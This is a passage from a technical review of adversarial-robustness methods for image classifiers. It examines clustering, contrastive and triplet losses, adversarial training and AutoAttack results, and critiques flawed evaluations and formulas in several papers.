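| Figure originally reported | 32.3% | 47.0% |
| PGD, each step a tenth of the limit | 17.0% | 44.9% |
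| PGD, each step a quarter of the limit | 13.8% | 44.8% |
| PGD, each step twice the limit | 4.4% | 46.5% |
| Self-adjusting PGD on gaps between class scores | 1.1% | 44.3% |
| FAB | 0.7% | 44.8% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 33.9% | 53.1% |
| All of AutoAttack | 0.3% | 44.0% |

Mustafa and colleagues had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so the attack could move a pixel value by at most the limit in total. A value that starts at one end of the permitted range has to move twice that far to reach the other. Running PGD for longer with the same step size roughly halved the reported figure, and larger steps removed most of what was left. Both changes had little effect on the adversarially trained network.

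The network passed the paper's three checks for gradient masking: iterative attacks beat FGSM, attacks with access to the network beat attacks transferred from another one, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew. It was still almost completely defenceless. Failing such a check is good evidence of a problem, but passing it only rules out the cruder forms of masking. Mustafa and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that included the prototype loss in its objective, but this lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The attack mostly needed more and larger steps.

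Croce and Hein apparently didn't test the adversarially trained version, so none of this directly refutes its 46.7%. That figure is probably too high, however, because it comes from the same ten-step attack. Adversarial training also raised this network's clean accuracy, which is odd because it usually lowers clean accuracy by several points.

### A radius for nearest-centre classifiers

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, have a better theoretical argument. Their classifier gives an image the label of the closest class centre in the last hidden layer. Suppose that there are two classes with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, that the image's features $f(x)$ lie at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from them, and that $d_1$ is smaller. The label changes at the plane halfway between the centres, and the distance from $f(x)$ to that plane is

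$$\frac{d_2^2 - d_1^2}{2\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|}$$

With $L$ as the network's Lipschitz constant, the label is therefore safe against any perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{d_2^2 - d_1^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|}$$

Like the earlier exact formula for a pair of training points, this is at least as large as the simpler guarantee $(d_2 - d_1)/(2L)$.

With more than two classes, a correct radius takes the minimum of the formula over all the other classes' centres. Alfarra and colleagues say that it is enough to consider the two closest centres, but this can overestimate the radius. Suppose that the features are a single number, currently 0, that the centre of the image's own class is at 1, and that the other classes have centres at 2 and −2.2. The two closest centres are at 1 and 2, and the formula gives a distance of 1.5 to the boundary between them. But the features only have to move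 0.6 in the other direction to be closer to −2.2 than to 1.

Using the radius also requires knowing $L$. Alfarra and colleagues estimated $L$ tightly for a three-layer network with 20 hidden units on synthetic data, so they could report the share of points with a guaranteed radius of a given size. For the image classifiers, they instead report accuracy under PGD, which counts only the images on which one attack failed and doesn't rule out every attack below a certain Euclidean size, as the radius does.

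The guarantee and the PGD attack also measure perturbations differently. The guarantee uses Euclidean distance, while the attack was limited to 8/255 in the maximum norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, that limit allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74, so the guaranteed radius must be larger than 1.74 to cover the whole attack. If two centres are 10 apart and an image's features lie on the line between them, 1 away from their own centre, the boundary is 4 away in feature space. The guaranteed radius is then $4/L$, which exceeds 1.74 only if $L$ is below about 2.3.

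### The Magnet loss

Alfarra and colleagues train for a large numerator in the radius and leave $L$ alone. They use the Magnet loss, an existing loss that lets each class keep several clusters. Let $\mu$ be the closest centre of the image's own class, and let $\nu$ run over the centres of all the other classes:

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; \alpha + \frac{\|f(x) - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sum_{\nu} e^{-\|f(x) - \nu\|^2 / 2\sigma^2} \right)$$

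The second term pulls the image towards its own cluster and the third pushes it away from clusters of other classes, especially close ones. The loss is much like a soft nearest-neighbour loss that compares the image with cluster centres instead of individual images, at a temperature of $2\sigma^2$. $\sigma^2$ is roughly the average squared distance between images and their own centres, so it grows with the features, and a network can't reduce the loss just by enlarging them.

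With a single other cluster, the loss reaches zero once the image's squared distance to that cluster's centre exceeds its squared distance to its own centre by $2\alpha\sigma^2$. With $\alpha = 12.5$, the value used for CIFAR-10, an image at a typical distance $\sigma$ from its own centre must be about $5.1\sigma$ from the other centre for the loss to reach zero.

The complete method, ClusTR, first trains a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, then removes the final layer and continues training with the Magnet loss for at least 30 epochs. Each class has two clusters, which k-means (a standard clustering algorithm) recomputes after every epoch.

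They also tested whether the second stage is necessary by applying k-means directly to the features of an ordinary network. The network's own output was correct on 95.0% of CIFAR-10 test images, but the cluster-based classifier was correct on only 21.6%. This is surprisingly low, given Papyan and colleagues' finding that a well-trained network's output comes to match the nearest class average. The way the clusters were computed may explain the result, so I would not conclude much about ordinary features from it.

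### ClusTR under PGD

The following results are for PGD with 100 steps, ten starting points and a limit of 8/255. Free adversarial training is a variant that needs less compute because it uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | SVHN clean | SVHN PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 95.0% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.0% |
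| Magnet loss from the start | 83.1% | 22.5% | 92.0% | 38.6% |
| ClusTR | 87.3% | 47.8% | 94.3% | 50.8% |
| Free adversarial training | 86.0% | 46.2% | 87.0% | 46.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 91.6% | 55.3% |
| ClusTR with one-step TRADES | 91.0% | 74.0% | 95.1% | 84.8% |

Alfarra and colleagues claim that ClusTR beats adversarial training by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on SVHN, but these gains are over free adversarial training, under PGD with 20 steps. With 100 steps, the gain on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 1.6 points and the gain on SVHN grows slightly. TRADES beats ClusTR on both datasets.

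Starting from a trained network more than doubled the Magnet loss's PGD score on CIFAR-10. The radius doesn't explain why, since both versions minimise the same loss. The first stage of training may have made the network either less sensitive or harder for PGD to attack.

There are good reasons to suspect the latter. PGD maximised the cross-entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which come from the same exponentials as the Magnet loss. When an image's Magnet loss is zero, the wrong classes have a total probability of at most $e^{-12.5}$, or about four in a million. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks with that probability. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless the computer rounds it to zero, which can happen for images deeper inside their clusters. Croce and Hein demonstrated this problem on another CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry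 of its gradient was zero and PGD achieved little, but dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, made the attack work.

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes a closely related loss, which pulls features towards fixed, evenly spread class centres. This loss failed in much the same way. Croce and Hein tested a network trained on clean images with this loss. Its accuracy was 93.5% on clean images and 89.5% under self-adjusting PGD that maximised cross-entropy. The same attack reduced accuracy to zero when it used the gaps between class scores instead.

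The ClusTR paper includes one adaptive attack, which maximises the Magnet loss instead of cross-entropy. Alfarra and colleagues ran it only on the version with one-step TRADES, whose accuracy fell from 74.0% to 66.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.8% to 78.8% on SVHN. They call the drop marginal, but with only the objective changed, the attack found successful perturbations for another 7.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, so the original attack was clearly missing some. The adaptive attack may miss some too, because the Magnet loss is cut off at zero. If the attack used the loss as defined, the gradient is zero for every image that meets the margin, and the attack can't start on these best-separated images. Removing the cut-off would fix this.

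The combined method's scores are also implausibly high. On RobustBench, the networks ranked 33rd to 36th for CIFAR-10 keep between 59.5% and 60.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and all four are wider than a ResNet-18. The combined method's accuracy falls very slowly as the perturbation limit grows. At 25.5/255, a tenth of the full pixel range, it scored 71% on SVHN, more than TRADES did at 8/255. Alfarra and colleagues present this as a sign that the robustness isn't tied to one limit. It could equally mean that the attack gets stuck, and raising the limit until any image is allowed would help distinguish the two explanations.

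The paper has no AutoAttack results, and Alfarra and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim robustness to attacks other than PGD. So ClusTR's 47.8% without adversarial training is an untested upper bound. They didn't run even their own adaptive attack on that model.

### Why contrastive training without labels spreads the classes out

SimCLR is a contrastive method that trains without class labels, so it pushes each anchor image away from everything in the batch except the anchor's own altered copy. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the images it pushes away belong to the same class as the anchor.

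Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that self-supervised contrastive learning makes features easier to attack. With large batches, the contrastive loss approaches the sum of two terms, one that keeps the copies of an image together and one that spreads all the images evenly over a sphere. An even spread leaves no empty space between classes, so many images end up close to a class boundary. The supervised contrastive loss instead lets each class shrink into a small region.

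They measured the average distance between images of different classes and divided it by the average distance between images of the same class. If the images were spread over the sphere without regard to class, this ratio would be 1. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.19 when the network was trained without labels and 1.98 when it was trained with them. Features with a ratio close to 1 can still be useful, because an image's few nearest neighbours can share its class even when the class as a whole is widely scattered. The network trained without labels classified 92.7% of clean test images correctly.

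### Contrastive features under attack

To compare robustness, Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 1,000 epochs with each loss and averaged the results over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 11.9% |
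| Contrastive, no labels | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 8.7% |

Training without labels gave the least robust network on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The supervised contrastive loss gave a more robust network than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 but a less robust one on CIFAR-100, so making classes compact does not reliably improve robustness over ordinary training.

In the last two columns, the attacker can change each value by at most 1/255, one step of an 8-bit image. At the usual limit of 8/255, Gupta and colleagues report 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained with and without labels. The network trained with labels is probably the supervised contrastive one, since it has the same clean accuracy. If so, this kind of network scored 38.8% under FGSM and 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same limit.

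A further experiment gives better evidence that pushing apart images of the same class harms robustness. Gupta and colleagues changed SimCLR so that it stops pushing away images whose features are already very similar to the anchor's, since these probably share its class. The similarity threshold starts high and falls during training, as the features become more reliable. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap to the supervised contrastive network without using any labels. Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points, too little to explain the gain in robustness.

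Networks trained on ImageNet fit the same explanation, though they differ in more than their loss. Under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, a ResNet-50 trained with labels was right on 16.2% of images and SimCLR on 4.4%. BYOL, which also uses no labels but doesn't push images apart, reached 17.3%. (A change of 0.25/255 is smaller than an ordinary image file can store, so these figures measure sensitivity more than any practical threat.)

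*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* also found contrastive training without labels to be the least robust of the three under PGD, and adding a loss that uses labels improved robustness. Another attack in the paper maximises the contrastive loss of the features and ignores the classifier on top of them. At 4/255, the smallest limit tested, the supervised contrastive network kept 30.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the one without labels 19.6%. The supervised network had higher clean accuracy, 93.6% against 84.3%, but it also kept a larger share of it. At the largest limit, 16/255, the two networks scored 10.1% and 7.2%, no better than chance.

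### The December 2024 study

Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, report that the supervised contrastive loss improves robustness on CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-18s with a mix of this loss and cross-entropy, and tested them only with FGSM. Their three comparisons with ordinary training were:

| Method | Limit | Ordinary training | With the added loss |
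|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses from the start | 0.01 | 19.7% | 20.4% |
| Contrastive loss added after ordinary training | 0.01 | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Contrastive loss with margins | 0.02 | 12.0% | 12.6% |

The version with margins stops pulling two examples of the same class together once their cosine similarity reaches 0.5, and stops pushing two examples of different classes apart once their similarity falls to 0.1.

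These differences are too small to support the paper's conclusion. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of images alone. Accuracy also varies between networks trained from different random weights, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Adding the contrastive loss after ordinary training slightly lowered accuracy, and the gap grew to 1.1 points at a limit of 0.03. Even a clear gain would be weak evidence of robustness, because Mustafa and colleagues' clean-trained network scored 67.7% under the same attack, FGSM.

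### Which gains survive

At 8/255, no network trained only on clean images has kept a meaningful part of its robustness under AutoAttack in these tests. The contrast with adversarial training is clearest in the figures from Croce and Hein, all for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Adversarial training? | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype loss | Almost certainly not | 32.3% | 0.3% |
| Fixed class centres | No | 31.4% | 0.0% |
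| Fixed class centres | Yes | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| Free adversarial training | Yes | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | Yes | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The adversarially trained networks had also seemed more robust than they were, but they lost only 3 to 12 points and kept most of their robustness. ClusTR might be an exception, but its loss is very similar to the one with fixed centres and was tested with the same kind of attack, so there is no good reason to assume that it is.

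Contrastive losses still differ in robustness under AutoAttack, but only at perturbation limits of about 1/255 or 2/255. These differences show that pushing examples of the same class apart makes a network more fragile than it needs to be. Compacting the classes makes it about as robust as an ordinarily trained network, which is still very easy to fool.

None of these experiments used a vote among nearest neighbours, though ClusTR's nearest-centre rule is the closest to one. A vote would probably not make the features robust, since most of the attacked image's neighbours would also belong to the wrong class. A clustering loss might still be useful alongside adversarial training. The network with fixed centres used a much smaller ResNet than Mądry and colleagues' network and reached almost the same AutoAttack score, although its clean accuracy was six points lower.

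## Triplet and contrastive losses added to adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the images in every batch, so a triplet or contrastive loss can include the attacked images among the points it clusters. If the loss uses only clean images, a network can lower it by amplifying small differences that an attacker can easily reverse. Attacking an image moves its features, so a loss that includes attacked images stays high unless the margin between the classes is larger than that movement.

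In an earlier example, a separating loss doubled the margin between two classes from 4 to 8 but raised the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 30. If an attacker can change the image by 0.15, the features move by at most 1.5 in the original network and 4.5 in the separated one, and the margin shrinks by at most twice as much. In the worst case, the attacked image is still closer to its own class by 4 − 3 = 1 in the original network, but closer to the wrong class by 9 − 8 = 1 in the separated one. A triplet loss would therefore be lower for the separated network on clean images but lower for the original network on attacked images.

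Cross-entropy on attacked images already discourages this kind of movement, because the output layer computes the class scores from the same features. The extra loss is worth adding only if it improves on cross-entropy alone. Apart from one experiment on image retrieval, the results below are for the network's ordinary output layer.

### Triplets with an attacked anchor

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, first used t-SNE, which maps points to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, to plot the last-hidden-layer features of clean and attacked images in several CIFAR-10 networks. In an ordinary network, attacked trucks that the network labelled "bird" landed in the middle of the clean birds. With adversarial training, some stayed apart, but most still lay inside the bird cluster. The plots include only successful attacks, so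 some closeness to the birds is inevitable.

Their method adds a triplet loss on the last hidden layer. For each image, training does the following:

1. Attack the image with PGD, maximising cross-entropy. The attacked image is the anchor.
2. Pick a random clean image of the same class as the positive example.
3. Search a batch of clean images from other classes for the one whose features are closest to the anchor's, and use it as the negative example.
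4. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy of the anchor, the triplet loss and a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors.

The distance depends only on the angle between feature vectors, so a network can't satisfy the margin by enlarging its features. The attack leaves out the triplet loss because including it would have slowed training.

The attacked image serves as the anchor because the anchor appears in both distances of the triplet loss, and the attacked image is usually the one closest to the boundary between the classes. The search for a close negative serves the same purpose as FaceNet's search for hard triplets. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the results were:

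| Training | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% | 45.16% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% | 45.97% |
| Triplet, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% | 49.63% |
| Triplet, clean anchor | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% | 49.29% |
| Triplet, attacked anchor | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% | 50.09% |

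Adversarial logit pairing, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, penalises differences between the class scores of a clean image and its attacked copy. The paper's headline result is a 4.12-point gain over this method under the momentum attack, an iterative attack that averages its gradients over the steps. The gain over plain adversarial training was 4.8 points under PGD with 20 restarts.

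Restarts changed the ranking considerably. They removed most of logit pairing's advantage over adversarial training, and the version with random negatives lost more than four points. The full method lost only 1.6 points, which is reassuring, but Mao and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed and so couldn't test against it, and even 20 restarts of PGD all use the same objective and step size.

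Choosing negatives from more candidates raised accuracy under PGD from 49.94% with one candidate to 51.22% with 1,000, but accuracy fell to 50.20% with 2,000. The rise was uneven, so the best number is uncertain. Each training step took more than three times as long with 2,000 candidates as with one.

The gains on other datasets varied. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts and a perturbation limit of 0.3 rose from 93.87% with adversarial training to 96.79%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose only from 19.25% to 20.47%, while clean accuracy fell by almost four points. The CIFAR-10 network was trained only on attacks limited in the maximum norm, but its accuracy under a Euclidean PGD attack also rose, from 36.8% to 41.1%.

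To check whether the features had changed as intended, they measured how far misclassified attacked images lay from clean images of the class they were mistaken for, and divided this by the typical distance within that class. On MNIST, the triplet loss raised this ratio from 1.31 to 1.85. On CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, it rose only from 1.05 to 1.09, even though accuracy improved more than on MNIST. Greater separation from the wrong class therefore doesn't explain the gain on CIFAR-10 very well. The ratio also leaves out the images that were classified correctly only because of the triplet loss, and these might account for most of the effect.

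### Adversarial supervised contrastive learning

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, replaced the triplets with the supervised contrastive loss. They paired each clean image with its PGD copy, where Khosla and colleagues had used two randomly altered copies, so the loss directly pulls the attacked image's features towards those of the clean image. It also pulls both towards the clean and attacked versions of other images in the same class. As in Mao and colleagues' method, the attack maximises cross-entropy.

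The full objective also includes cross-entropy on clean and attacked images, and a consistency term that penalises differences between the network's predictions for the two, much like the penalty in TRADES.

Bui and colleagues motivate the contrastive loss with the ratio of the average cosine distance between images of the same class to the average distance between images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made both distances much smaller than ordinary training did, but the same-class distance shrank proportionally more, so the ratio fell. Because cosine distance ignores the size of the features, these measurements are cleaner evidence about distances in robust networks than Frosst and colleagues' comparison at a fixed temperature, though they cover only the last hidden layer.

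The ratio ranks training methods correctly by robustness but predicts the size of the differences poorly. In a 20-layer ResNet, it was 0.64 with adversarial training and 0.63 with an earlier method from the same group, yet the earlier method was 3.4 points more accurate under PGD. The contrastive method reduced the ratio to 0.49 but gained only another 1.2 points.

Tests that add each term separately show more clearly where the robustness comes from:

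| Added to adversarial training | ResNet-20 clean | ResNet-20 AutoAttack | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8% | 36.1% | 82.8% | 48.8% |
| Contrastive loss | 80.1% | 34.7% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| Consistency term | 75.4% | 40.0% | 83.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 76.4% | 40.9% | 84.5% | 49.7% |

On the ResNet-20, which is much smaller than the ResNet-18 despite its name, the consistency term provided most of the gain, and the contrastive loss by itself lowered robust accuracy. The AutoAttack figures come from only 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. But accuracy under PGD, measured on all 10,000 images, also fell, from 48.1% to between 45.6% and 46.7% for the four loss weights tested.

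On the ResNet-18, by contrast, the contrastive loss raised both clean and robust accuracy, which is unusual for a change to adversarial training. These runs apparently left clean images out of the cross-entropy, while the ResNet-20 runs included them. Without the consistency term, the contrastive loss was then the only part of ResNet-18 training that used clean images. Part of the benefit on this larger network may therefore come from training on clean images, and adding clean cross-entropy to the baseline would test this.

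Bui and colleagues also found that most comparisons in a batch are unnecessary. Their best version pulls an image towards another of the same class, or pushes it away from one of a different class, only if the network currently gives both images the same label. If the network gives a dog and some cats the same label, for example, training pushes the dog away from those cats but not from sharks that get a different label. By the end of training, this kept 42.8% of the same-class (positive) examples and 6.3% of the different-class (negative) ones. On the ResNet-20, AutoAttack accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 40.9% when using every example, a difference of 11 of the 1,000 test images.

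### Adversarial training for image retrieval

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. The network can then recognise classes that were absent from training by finding the nearest labelled reference image, without an output layer. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied adversarial training to these networks.

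The loss for one image depends on others, so someone must choose which images to attack during training. Attacking all of them together would be too slow. Panum and colleagues attacked the positive example, moving it away from the same-class image it was paired with, because very small distances to negative examples can make training unstable. To save time, they used a single FGSM step from a random starting point.

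With the contrastive loss, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour had the right class was:

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, clean | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200-2011) | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars (CARS196) | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Products (SOP) | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |

In the ordinary networks, a loss that clusters clean images again gave almost no protection. Adversarial training helped substantially and reduced clean accuracy only modestly. With the triplet loss, accuracy on attacked product images was only 39.3%, so the choice of loss can matter a great deal here.

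However, the attack was fairly weak, so the figures for the robust networks are probably too high. It took five PGD steps with a limit of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, and moved each image away from the nearest example of its own class. A stronger attack would also move the image towards a particular example of another class, since the image has to end up closer to that example than to any of its own class.

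### When accuracy rises under attack

*Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gains for the output layer. The contrastive part of its method acts on pairs of images with different true classes. If the network gives both the same label, a penalty lowers the probability of that label. The negative examples are adversarially perturbed to look like the anchor's class. The other part, reverse attention, multiplies each feature by the output layer's weight for one class, then recomputes the class scores. This is the true class during training and the network's first prediction during testing.

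Adding this to Mądry and colleagues' method on a ResNet-18 gave 85.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 89.03% under PGD. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a working attack can't be higher than on clean images. The model misclassified at least 3.9% of the test images when they were clean but classified them correctly under PGD, which means that PGD's gradients were misleading.

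The formula for reverse attention suggests why. Let $z_i$ be the features and $\omega_{ij}$ the weight of feature $i$ for class $j$. If the network first predicts class $h$, the new score for class $j$ is

$$s'_j = \sum_i \omega_{ij}\, \omega_{ih}\, z_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s'_h = \sum_i \omega_{ih}^2\, z_i$$

The squared weights are never negative. If the features aren't negative either, as is usual after ReLU units, the second calculation strongly favours the class the network had already picked. To fool the network, an attacker has to change that first choice, but the choice is a hard maximum with no useful gradient. Squaring also removes the sign of the weights, so a feature that counted as evidence against class $h$ now seems to support it, and the attack may push that feature in the wrong direction.

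Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that uses the scores from before the reverse-attention step, which reduced the 89.03% to 54.43%. Adding the step to a network trained without it raised accuracy under PGD by 31 points with little effect on clean accuracy. They present this as a low-overhead defence for deployed systems. But the network's weights did not change and its predictions on clean images barely did, so the result is better evidence that the step interferes with PGD than that it makes the network more robust.

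Standard AutoAttack didn't remove the effect, leaving the TRADES version with 59.70% accuracy on the ResNet-18, against 45.44% for TRADES alone. With the adaptive version of AutoAttack, reported for two larger networks, the gains over TRADES were only 0.74 and 1.20 points. An automatic attack can overestimate robustness when the forward pass contains a hard choice it cannot differentiate through, such as a neighbour vote.

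### Nearest-neighbour projection removal

In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) try to separate the classes by changing the network's output vectors during training. For each attacked image, the method finds the closest vector in the batch from another class. Before computing the loss, it is supposed to remove the part of the image's own vector that points in the neighbour's direction, and to do the same for the clean image. The paper's theory treats these vectors as the class scores, or logits.

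The evidence that such overlap is a problem comes from an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples. Singh and colleagues reduced its features to two dimensions, looked up each digit's ten nearest neighbours among the other classes, and found that most of these neighbours came from a single class. They conclude that images often have neighbours of the wrong class even after adversarial training. The search does show which classes lie next to each other, but it excluded the digit's own class, so it could only return neighbours of the wrong class.

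The AutoAttack results, all with a limit of 8/255, were:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 47.63% | 24.60% | 45.96% | – |
| TRADES | 49.37% | 24.71% | 49.51% | 52.94% |
| MART | 47.49% | 25.13% | 44.98% | 51.10% |
| Squeeze training | 50.50% | 25.61% | 50.54% | 53.54% |
| SCARL | 50.45% | 25.82% | – | – |
| Projection removal | 49.14% | 26.31% | 48.35% | 51.33% |

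The first three columns are for a ResNet-18 and the last for a WideResNet-34-10. Squeeze training considers both the permitted perturbation that worsens the prediction and the one that improves it, and penalises the difference between them. SCARL aligns image features with text representations of the classes.

Singh and colleagues added their method to MART, and it beat MART alone in every column, though by only 0.23 points on the larger network. It had the highest score on CIFAR-100, half a point ahead of SCARL, but trailed both TRADES and squeeze training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Under the weaker 20-step PGD attack, it narrowly led on CIFAR-10, at 54.82% against 54.62% for squeeze training. Small differences are less reliable because they copied some of the baselines from earlier papers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also oddly higher under 100 steps of PGD (32.34%) than under 20 (31.55%), although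 a longer attack should be at least as effective.

The explanation for these gains has a more basic problem. Write $z$ for the image's vector and $n$ for its neighbour's. The printed formula is

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\, \frac{\langle z, n \rangle}{\|z\|^2}\, z = \left(1 - \lambda\, \frac{\langle z, n \rangle}{\|z\|^2}\right) z$$

This subtracts a multiple of $z$ from $z$, so it changes the vector's length and leaves its direction alone. Removing the neighbour's direction would require subtracting a multiple of $n$:

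$$z - \lambda\, \frac{\langle z, n \rangle}{\|n\|^2}\, n$$

Suppose an image of class A has scores $z = (4, 1, 0)$ for classes A, B and C, and its neighbour from class B has scores $n = (3, 4, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, removing the component of $z$ along $n$ gives $(2.08, -1.56, 0)$, which is at right angles to $n$. Class A's lead over class B grows from 3 to 3.64. The printed formula instead gives about $(0.24, 0.06, 0)$, which keeps the scores in proportion but shrinks the lead to 0.18.

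The experiments used $\lambda = 0.001$, so both operations have a tiny effect. In this example, the printed formula reduces the lead from 3 to about 2.997, while true removal raises it to about 3.001. The paper's pseudocode divides by $\|z\|$ instead of $\|z\|^2$, so the correction is somewhat larger but still only rescales $z$.

The rescaling still depends somewhat on the neighbour, because the inner product $\langle z, n \rangle$ sets its size. For a correctly classified image, larger scores in the same proportions give a lower cross-entropy. If gradients pass through the scaling factor, the network can therefore lower its loss slightly by making the inner product smaller, which would push the two images apart. For a badly misclassified image, the effect reverses. With $\lambda = 0.001$, this push is so weak that it is hard to see how it could add 1.65 points over MART.

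Singh and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't support the explanation either. They argue that the correction multiplies the last layer's Lipschitz constant by about $1 - \lambda$, which is a reduction of 0.1% at the value of $\lambda$ they used. The margins between the scores shrink by the same factor, so the classifier is no harder to fool. The factor also differs from image to image, so the correction isn't equivalent to a single last layer with smaller weights.

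The accuracy figures may still be right. The released code might remove the neighbour's direction correctly, or the gain might come from another difference from MART. The printed loss, for instance, adds the losses on attacked and clean images and weights the clean loss six times as heavily on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.0001 to 0.1, compared with 54.02% for MART. A run with $\lambda = 0$ and everything else unchanged would show whether the correction has any effect.

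Singh and colleagues report better-separated classes on attacked CIFAR-100 images. The Fisher ratio, which compares the spread between classes with the spread within them, rose from 0.13 to 0.46. The silhouette score, which is positive when images are on average closer to their own class than to the nearest other class, rose from −0.008 to 0.009. The maximum silhouette score is 1, so the classes still overlapped heavily.

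### Attacking the contrastive loss itself

The attacks in Mao and colleagues' and Bui and colleagues' training look for a wrong label. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, instead attack the arrangement of the features. Their attack moves an image's features away from clean images of its own class and towards those of other classes. The weights then change to undo this:

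$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}}(\delta) \right]$$

Both terms are supervised contrastive losses. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ uses only clean images, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}}$ compares an attacked anchor with clean images. After this stage, the feature layers are frozen and only the linear output layer is trained, on attacked images.

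The clean comparison images give the anchor a stable target. If they were attacked too, some images from the anchor's class would move towards other classes, and pulling the anchor towards those images could move it towards the wrong classes as well. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* raises a related concern about contrastive training without labels, where pulling an image towards its attacked copy can also pull it towards different images that the copy has come to resemble. Its method therefore treats attacked copies as weaker positives or as hard negatives.

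Park and colleagues tested a version that used only attacked images in the contrastive loss. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its accuracy under PGD was 43.0%, compared with 57.8% for the full method. Another version generated attacks to increase cross-entropy and used a contrastive loss only when updating the weights. It scored 41.4%, but it also trained the whole network in one stage, so the choice of attack isn't its only difference from the full method.

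Under AutoAttack the full method scored 52.05%, with an impressive 91.01% on clean images. TRADES scored only 40.03% in the same table, which makes the gain look enormous. But the score for TRADES is far below what other papers report for the same type of network, dataset and perturbation limit:

| Source of the figures | Mądry and colleagues' method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 47.63% | 49.37% |
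| Bui and colleagues | 48.81% | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | 42.14% | 45.44% |
| Park and colleagues | 38.15% | 40.03% |

The TRADES scores in the table differ by more than nine points, which is more than most of the gains these papers claim for their own methods. Training length, learning rate and the choice of which saved network to test can all affect such scores. Compared with the best TRADES score in the table, Park and colleagues' method would have an advantage of 2.7 points instead of 12.

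Two other results are reasons for caution. The method's accuracy rose when PGD had more steps, which suggests that the attack wasn't working properly. An adaptive attack that maximised the contrastive loss fooled the network on 29.0% of the images, while ordinary PGD fooled it on 42.2%. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is a poor attack, and its result doesn't show whether a better one exists, though the paper takes it as a sign of robustness. The AutoAttack result is stronger evidence because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

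### A theoretical bound for robust pre-training

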